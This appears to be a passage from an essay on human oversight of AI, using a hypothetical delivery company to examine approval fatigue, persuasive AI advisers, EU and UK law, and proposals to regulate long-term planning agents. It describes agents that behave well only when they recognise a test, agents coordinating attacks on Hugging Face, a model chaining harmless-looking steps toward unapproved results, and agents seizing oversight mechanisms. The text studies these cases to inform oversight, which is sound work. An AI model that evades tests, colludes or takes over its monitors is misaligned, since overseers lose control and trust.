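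But a low figure doesn't prove she has little influence. Suppose that in her first month she refused every plan that kept drivers on the road for more than ten hours, and the proposing component learned to stop drafting such plans. She no longer has to refuse any, so by this measure her veto carries no information, yet it still shapes every plan she receives. Refusals also become rarer when proposals get better. To find out whether her veto still works or she just signs plans out of habit, the company would have to look at what the system has stopped proposing, or include a bad plan on purpose and see whether she notices.

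### How people respond to requests for approval

Anthropic has tried something close to the bad-plan test with Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse only 3 per cent of these requests, the same rate as in the calculation. When Claude shows them a plan for the whole job, they reject 39 per cent. Each answer about a plan therefore carries about 0.96 bits, five times as much as an answer about a single command. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people who approve individual steps without much thought may still have views about the whole plan.

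A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

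The results also show how little a person may add to an automated check. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught six. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Having the testers review commands after the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers mostly caught dangerous commands that the check also caught, so a human reviewer is probably more useful with a different question to answer or different information to work from.

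Under the invented figures in the section on competition, a director was worth having if she caught at least one dangerous proposal in ten. The testers caught slightly more than that on average, but well below it by the end of a long session.

People who use an agent a lot are more likely to let it run without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public interface for developers. New users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

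Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems a reasonable way to supervise programming, where a mistake often shows up within minutes. It would work less well for the delivery company's director, because an unwanted expansion doesn't look like a fault in any one week. The interruption rate also counts only the problems that users noticed.

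### What happens when the work outgrows the reviewers

The largest body of evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many completed code changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The researchers had records of 196,212 proposed changes, including who reviewed each one and whether the reviewer wrote anything.

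The company reached its target after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many proposed changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
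| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved the additional ones without comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume have the same baseline, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. A firm that counted only comments could have concluded that its oversight was improving.

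The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer either. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes hard to maintain. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear. The delivery company would face the same uncertainty if its director stopped reading the weekly plans and nothing went wrong for a year.

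### Following advice that is wrong

People also follow bad advice when they have time to think. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. Some had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

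When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust, relying on the accurate adviser 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion.

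The questions were deliberately hard, so participants knew little they could use to judge the advice. But a director who asks whether Ashby will still be profitable in five years is in much the same position, and nobody can show her the correct answer soon afterwards.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In three experiments, 1,372 people could consult a chatbot the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they did 25 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 per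 cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

On these figures, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Relying on AI can therefore be sensible in ordinary work, but it is a poor habit in an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

Small payments and immediate feedback can together weaken this habit. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a third experiment, with 450 people, in which half the participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others, but still accepted more than half of it.

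People seem to hold on to their own judgement better when they're deciding what they want. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but the average donation was similar in all three groups. It was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

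The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their choice in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly the same as the human advisers.

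This is partly reassuring for the director, who could keep control of the goal. If she firmly wants the company to stay in its present towns, an agreeable AI may not talk her out of it. But it also may not warn her if staying is a mistake, and no other adviser has enough information to challenge her goal.

### An adviser that tries to persuade

Nobody had told the AI in that experiment to seek a larger donation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed AI systems to persuade people and compared them with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI shifted their ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the 56 debaters included four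 world champions and had chosen the topics themselves.

The researchers also tested how well professional fundraisers and AI could persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These results are evidence against Barak and Edelman's doubt that superior intelligence helps much in manipulating people. However, all the conversations were between strangers, and a director who knows her business may be harder to persuade.

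The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, this fell to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

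An easy precaution, therefore, would be for the company to limit each proposal to a page and a handful of claims, and have someone outside the system check those claims before the director reads it. As Drexler recommended, the company should also avoid rewarding the proposing component when the director approves a proposal, because such rewards could train the component to do what Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to do.

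A delay between hearing the AI's argument and making the decision might also help. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers didn't measure how quickly it faded, so we can't say whether two weeks would be long enough. But a director who signs a lease on the day she hears the argument is deciding when its effect is probably strongest, and the lease may last for years.

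### What the law counts as a human decision

Courts have had to decide whether a machine's recommendation can count as the real decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that seriously affect individuals and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Lenders then decide whether to lend, so SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied information.

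The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit was serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The difficult question was whether a score is a decision. The Court held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The crucial fact, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

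The Court was worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could say that its human staff had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that this would allow companies to get round Article 22. A rejected customer might also ask the bank how the score worked and find that the bank didn't know.

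Article 22 protects individuals, so it wouldn't cover the delivery company's choice of towns. But the Court's approach is still useful because it focuses on what determined the outcome rather than who gave final approval. By that standard, if the director signs the top-scoring plan almost every week, the evaluator's score may well be the real decision. Her record of approvals doesn't prove this, since she might agree with the plan each week. The Court could set that possibility aside because it was protecting customers' rights, but the company wants to know whose judgement matters.

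Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Developers of "high-risk" AI must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

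The listed uses include assigning tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the delivery company operated in the EU and its system assigned routes to drivers in this way, Article 14 would require proper human oversight of the rota, but not of the plan to expand into eleven towns.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals more directly with whether the human matters, by treating a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful. The Act doesn't generally forbid solely automated decisions, but people affected by significant ones must be able to learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

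Requiring "meaningful" review is better than requiring a signature, though the word is vague. The experiments suggest judging review by how often the reviewer catches planted errors and how long she has for each case, and a regulator could measure both. Like the EU rules, this standard covers decisions about particular people, so a company could fully meet it even if no person had chosen the company's strategy.

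### Does requiring a human do any good?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight often does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and shift blame from the officials who adopted it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the plan for human oversight works, and would let the public review that case.

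Much of the newer evidence supports him. In the Anthropic trial, requiring a person to approve every dangerous command would have stopped about one command in seven, even though such a policy looks strict.

A defender of human oversight can reply that the trial tested a particularly bad version of it. People rejected far more when they saw whole plans, and they rejected far more faulty advice when they had feedback and a small reward. There are also reasons besides catching errors to have a person in charge. The director may be worse than the software at spotting a dangerous command and still be the right person to decide whether the company should grow.

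The reply is convincing about goals but less convincing about errors, because people still accepted most of the bad advice even under the improved conditions. It also doesn't refute Green's proposal. If good design makes human oversight work, the company should be able to show this before relying on the director, for example by planting flawed plans and counting how many she finds.

### What the delivery company would have to change

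The company's biggest change would be to ask the director about the strategy. At a quarterly review, she could decide whether to continue it, using a summary like the one suggested earlier, plus the company's commitments and the cost of stopping. But the Ashby example shows that quarterly reviews aren't enough, because the company could sign a lease the week after one. Any plan that starts a long commitment should come to her with its full expected cost before the first payment.

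She could find the time by giving up some of her weekly reading. An hour every Monday is 13 hours a quarter, nearly two working days. Automated checks could look for unsafe rotas and pricing mistakes instead, and may well do it better than she does. But if the company takes away the weekly plans and then postpones the quarterly review, she will have less influence than before.

At each review she would need at least two proposals that start from different aims. One component might propose expansion and another better service in the present towns, without seeing each other's case. If both used the same forecasts, they could make the same mistake, so one of them should use separate data. She should also write down what she would do before she reads the proposals. This may not stop the AI from swaying her, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were swayed even though they had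 answered first, but it would record how often she changed her mind and in which direction.

The record should include her reasons and what she expects to happen soon if they are right. A prediction such as "We will have 800 customers in Ashby by June, without cutting prices again" can turn out to be wrong in time to affect the next review, whereas she could learn nothing from "Ashby will grow" until years later. Early results are an imperfect guide to a long-term strategy, but they give her some of the feedback that participants needed to tell good advisers from bad ones.

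Finally, the board should hold people responsible for what they could actually change. If the director can refuse a town but can't change the scoring formula, she should answer for her decisions about towns, and the board for the formula. The SCHUFA judgment supports this, since the Court was willing to treat the agency's score as a decision even though the lender made the final one. If step 143 in a plan of 200 causes an exhausted driver to crash, the director will have signed off on that step, but whoever decided that 18 seconds was long enough to read it should also be held responsible.

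## Oversight if the combined system makes the plan

If the AI components jointly make the delivery company's strategy, giving the director more time and better information won't be enough, because no plan she reads contains the strategy. Inspecting the components one at a time won't be enough either, because each can pass its own tests while the company does something the board would never have accepted.

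### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone connected AI components. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the standard approach to safety, in which engineers divide a system into components and assume that accidents begin when one of them fails. In one DC-10 airliner crash, for example, the cargo door failed, the floor collapsed and then the hydraulics failed. With this approach, engineers use stronger parts and add backups and barriers.

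Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks this approach misses a growing number of them. She told the engineering magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how the components interact. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes a line from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "safety is a system property, not a component property".

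Suppose one of the delivery company's components plans nine-hour routes of 120 parcels, and another schedules a second attempt the same evening for anyone who was out. If one customer in ten is out and each second attempt takes six minutes, the driver works another 72 minutes and passes a ten-hour safety limit, even though both components worked correctly. If a better routing component then fits 150 parcels into nine hours, the second attempts take 90 minutes and the driver is even more tired. *System safety* (2018) quotes Leveson's general point that improving one part can make the whole system worse.

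A backup routing component wouldn't help, since it would plan the same routes. Leveson's remedy is to enforce constraints on the whole system's behaviour. Here the constraint would be that no driver works more than ten hours, including second attempts. Some part of the system would need data on both the routes and the second attempts, and the power to hold parcels back until the next day.

The constraint also has to hold as the system changes. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's description of a system as a process that continually adapts, not a fixed design. The evaluator that learned the value of loyal customers began to favour price cuts after fifteen weeks, although nobody had changed its objective. An inspector who tested it in the first week would have found that it counted only immediate profit.

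Her method is harder to apply to strategy than to tired drivers. Everyone agrees that exhausted drivers are dangerous, so the company can set a limit in advance. To constrain a strategy, the board has to decide which long-term outcomes it would refuse before it knows what the system will propose. It could forbid pricing below cost for more than three months, or entering more than two new towns a year, and still get a strategy that follows both rules but that it dislikes.

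### A ban on planners that nobody can test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose banning the most capable systems. The group includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They define a long-term planning agent, or LTPA, as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

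Michael Cohen, the first author, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A regulator can't test whether a very capable agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity, because it might succeed. The regulator could stage an opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the test would have every reason to behave well until its developers released it. Cohen said that even if researchers published hundreds of papers showing that staged tests work, none would apply to agents that could recognise a test.

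The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) quotes the proposal's central rule that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The proposal would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. It counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, so regulators wouldn't have to show that it actually had them.

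In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimating how much training could produce them, and allowing everything below that level. He called the amount of computation used in training a crude measure and didn't commit to a figure.

The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that governments can stop people from building such agents unlawfully. Kolt and Hadfield make the general case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the fact that the organisations that build and deploy advanced systems hold much of the information governments need. With an assembled system, different organisations would hold different parts of this information. A model's maker knows how it trained the model, but only the delivery company knows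 that it connected the model to a price list and a budget for leases.

Cohen's argument about testing applies most clearly to a single agent that understands its situation. A component that only books vans may be unable to tell a simulated town from a real one, so the price experiments described earlier could still work on the delivery company. Such experiments would be less reliable for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. If those agents shared a message board, one that recognised a test could tell the others.

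### What the definition would cover

The delivery company's system couldn't take over anyone's infrastructure, so the ban would not cover it. But a far more capable system could have the same layout, so the company's system is a useful test of the definition.

| Part of the delivery company | Would it meet the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that scores results up to Sunday | No | Its horizon is a week |
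| Language model that writes a five-year plan on request | Probably not | It needn't choose the plan by its expected results |
| Evaluator that estimates the value of later states, on its own | Unclear | It rates situations but produces no plans |
| The same evaluator and the component that picks actions, together | Yes, if the discount factor is high enough | They choose actions for their later effects |
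| Parts that became a planner through accidental selection | Doubtful | They behave like a planner, but nobody designed one |
| System that drifts from town to town | No | Nothing chooses the towns for their later effects |

The word "designed" probably excludes planners that came about by accident. That makes the definition easier to apply, because an inspector can look for the design decision, such as a training objective that covers ten years. But people's main worry about combined systems is that they could become planners by accident.

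Removing the word would require every firm that connected a few AI components to prove that they didn't together form a planner, and the tests for this are slow and unreliable. A better compromise might be to extend the rule to anyone who knowingly keeps a combined planner running. If the delivery company's experiments showed that its strategy adapted to effects two years away even with automatic consent, the company could no longer say that it hadn't chosen to operate a planner.

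A developer could also try to avoid the rule by splitting a planner into two services: an evaluator that estimates the value of later states, and another service that uses those estimates to pick actions. Neither would look like a planner to a regulator who examined it alone, but together they would make the same choices as a single program. The definition therefore has to cover programs that work together, and the regulator has to decide which programs count as one system. If an outside firm sells its evaluator to 400 companies, the evaluator is part of 400 systems, and perhaps only three of them plan far ahead.

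Rules based on the amount of training would also need to change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A system could combine six models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ calculations each, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total, without any of them passing the threshold. Adding up the training doesn't solve this, because six weak translators may be no more dangerous than one. A thousand copies of a single model would also count as only one training run, although together they might achieve much more than one copy could.

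### Limiting how long a system acts alone

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) objects that training computation is a poor measure of agents that do much of their reasoning while in use. Regulators could also count the computation done in use, but they would struggle to decide where one run ends. An agent may store its results for another agent to use later, as the delivery company's components do in their shared record. An agent may also practise a plan until it can repeat it with very little computation.

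Osogami would limit how many actions an AI system can take before a person steps in. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very low-risk, regulators could allow sequences of T actions. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit might apply only to actions that affect the outside world, such as signing a lease, and not to internal reasoning steps.

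For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with a graph that records how one agent's actions lead to another's, and limits the graph's size. This limit suits combined systems better than testing each component. A central orchestrator could track the graph's size, and agents without an orchestrator could report their actions to each other. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that work together without anyone having arranged it.

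His rule has trouble with the delivery company for a simpler reason. If the system takes 200 steps a week and the count resets when the director signs the next plan, the system never exceeds a limit of 200. After two years it has taken 20,800 steps and entered eleven towns. So the limit protects the company only if she makes a real decision about where the steps are leading when she approves each plan.

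The evidence for raising the limit also gets weaker as sequences get longer. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the longer sequences, and a danger that first appears at step 50 could be undetectable in tests of 49 steps. Osogami accepts that his approach would slow the growth of AI autonomy and says this is intentional.

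### Whether a ban would be too broad or too weak

Cohen agrees with the usual complaint that a ban on a category of AI would include harmless systems, and he thinks some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent". But he doesn't think anyone can yet tell those from the dangerous ones, and he would relax the rules as the science improves.

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. An AI might need extraordinary abilities to imitate an essayist perfectly, but its essay would be no better than the essayist's. He is also happy for imitators to supervise other imitators, which he compares to an organisation of humans.

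Few leading models would now qualify, because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did when Cohen gave the interview. He described chatbots at the time as a hybrid that got its strength from imitating human text and used only weak reinforcement learning.

Human organisations make plans that last for decades, so even an organisation of AI systems that only imitate humans presumably could too. It might also have a million workers who never slept. A regulator that exempted each of these systems from oversight could unintentionally exempt the long-term planner they form together.

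Critics can also argue that a ban would be impossible to enforce, especially abroad. Cohen suggests that the United States could restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources, or sign treaties and verify compliance. If a ban isn't politically possible yet, he would start with export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

These controls are best suited to large training runs, which need a lot of specialised hardware. Connecting existing models needs very little, so an inspector might never notice it. A defender of the ban can reply that the models would still have to be very capable, and someone would have had to train them. That is reasonable, but it means controlling powerful general models because of what people might build from them. A ban aimed at long-term planners would then also restrict many models that aren't long-term planners.

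### Who is responsible for an assembled system

The EU's AI Act already assigns duties to several of the firms involved. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must give documentation to the firms that build on it. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority. The Act has no separate category for a firm that only connects other firms' models, but such a firm will usually count as the provider of the combined system.

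The delivery company assembled its system for its own use, so in the EU it would probably be both provider and deployer. It would be responsible even though it bought the language model from someone else. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing the system's purpose also takes on the provider's duties. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs.

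But most of a provider's duties apply only to high-risk uses. As with human oversight, they could cover how the company assigns routes to drivers without covering the expansion. Under the Act, a firm would therefore be responsible for the assembled system but wouldn't have to find out what strategy the system was following.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* comes closer to treating the whole system as something to assess. Its steering committee includes Bengio, Russell and an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The paper's principles for testing and deployment include "Multi-Agent Stability", and its principles for operation include interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. These principles don't settle which company has to pay when several companies' agents cause harm together.

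*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable without first identifying the employee at fault. This works well for the delivery company, which owns its whole system. It is harder to apply when one firm supplies the forecasts, another the scoring and a third the orchestrator. Each firm could show that its component did what the contract required, as the routing and redelivery components did.

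One answer is to make the firm that connects the components liable for what they do together, and let it recover money from any supplier whose component was faulty. That firm chose the combination and is in the best position to test it, but a small firm may not be able to pay. The paper proposes that agents deposit money before they take on high-stakes jobs and lose it if an independent overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Deposits would help when the firm can't pay, but not when the harm came from several careful agents working together.

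Oversight also requires being able to trace an agent to its owner. The paper proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier tied to a verified legal owner. Tech Policy Press describes a similar proposal for agent IDs by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues.

### Limits on memory, time and money

A company can also design its system to make long-term planning harder. The delivery company could wipe its evaluator's stored values every quarter. The evaluator needed fifteen weeks to learn that price cuts were worthwhile, so a quarterly reset would prevent it from learning this.

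This would cost the company £2,000 each time a rival appeared, because cutting prices was the better choice by that amount. The reset would also have to be thorough. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which studies AI agents with long-term memory, recommends deleting stored entries along with any indexes and caches made from them. Even a thorough reset would do nothing about drift, which doesn't depend on stored values.

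Limits on running time have a similar trade-off. Cohen proposes a strict version, "Boxed Myopic AI", in which an agent talks to a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. The agent therefore gains nothing from influencing the outside world, however well it understands that world. Cohen thinks people could build this, but says it couldn't interact with the economy at high speed. The delivery company could use such an agent to discuss next year's plans, but not to change prices every hour.

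The box makes the agent less likely to seek power for itself, but someone still has to judge the resulting plan, as with Drexler's planning services.

Spending limits work against both planning and drift if they apply to cumulative spending. Each weekly plan in the Ashby example cost £20,000 or less, so a weekly limit of £20,000 would have allowed all four. The company spent £50,000 on each of its eleven towns, or £550,000 in total. With a limit of £100,000 a year on expansion, it could have entered only four towns in two years. The limit would sometimes stop a good investment. It also controls only the pace of expansion, so the board would still have to decide whether the company should expand at all.

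### Separate parts and goals that expire

The company can keep the evaluator separate from the executors, so that the component that signs a lease can't change how the system scores leases. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes dividing agents into groups and routing requests between groups through a monitored gateway. This adds delay and can hide information that an executor needs.

Separation is more reliable if the component can't cross the boundary than if it is only told not to. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes what an agent's design makes possible from what its permissions allow, and warns that permissions and monitoring can't guarantee that a capable agent stays within those limits. For example, if an executor can rewrite its own settings, telling it to only write letters doesn't remove that ability.

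Separation usefully protects the score from tampering, but even perfect separation won't shorten the system's planning horizon, because the evaluator can still score actions by their long-term effects. The board therefore still has to ask what the score rewards.

That is a reason to give the goal an expiry date. People would have to renew it in writing every quarter, or the system would switch to the standing fallback. The board would have to review the scoring formula regularly, including the points for new customers. This would mainly take senior people's time, though they would also miss opportunities when they couldn't agree. Renewal can also become as routine as the Monday signature, so the board should have to choose between at least two formulas.

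Choosing the formula involves a trade-off. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends incentives that favour stable long-term results over short-term gains, which would discourage a component from winning this week's customers with promises it can't keep. But rewards for results years away also encourage long-term planning, which Cohen and colleagues want to keep out of the most capable systems. A parcel company's board may well be safer rewarding long-term results, but doing so with a very powerful system would give that system a reason to protect its plans from anyone who might change them.

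Precautions like these can also put a company at a disadvantage. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks cost money and take time, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. It suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This would require customers to value the certificate, and a hospital choosing medical software seems more likely to do so than someone sending a parcel.

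### Judging the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem the company found while employees used a model that could work alone for very long periods. Most of the company's safeguards checked one action at a time. The model sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring limited use.

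OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. It also gave users a clearer record of what the model had done. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped. This is another reason to renew goals regularly, since a system may lose track of a limit set at the beginning.

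OpenAI repeated a small number of earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted harmless work too often. These are OpenAI's judgements about its own product, and the improvement is hard to measure precisely because the repeated runs couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly.

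The post is about a single model, but the Hugging Face attackers spread their plans over hundreds of agents. A reviewer who followed one agent from start to finish would have seen only part of what the group was doing. To judge a combined system the same way, the company needs records that connect the components' actions.

For the delivery company, each entry would have to list the earlier entries that led to it. The entry for a letter to a landlord in Barton would link to that week's plan, the plan would link to its score, and the score would link to the customers gained by cutting prices in Ashby. An auditor could then trace the expansion backwards without reading all 20,800 steps. This would show her only what led to the lease. She would need to run an experiment to find out whether the system had cut prices in order to expand later.

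*Distributional AGI Safety* also recommends protecting such records from tampering. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changed an entry from March, the code in the next entry would no longer match it, and they would have to recalculate every later code to hide the change. The company could detect even that by regularly sending the latest code to an outside auditor. But a permanent record may contain details about drivers and customers that the company ought to delete. The company could keep those details elsewhere and put only a reference to them in the record.

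Stopping the system requires the same links. If the director switches off the orchestrator, the components may carry on with jobs it has already given them, and they may have passed work to others. Someone needs a complete list of these jobs and a safe way to end each one. Drivers should finish their routes or return to the depot, but the company may want to withdraw an offer to a landlord immediately. The company also needs a safe way to restart the system, because people will hesitate to stop it if a false alarm means losing a week of deliveries.

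Whoever controls the records and the power to stop the system could also misuse them. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, might take over the central oversight mechanisms. The delivery company should therefore keep the records and the stop control outside the system and have more than one person check them. At present, its only history of the expansion is a shared record that every component can change.
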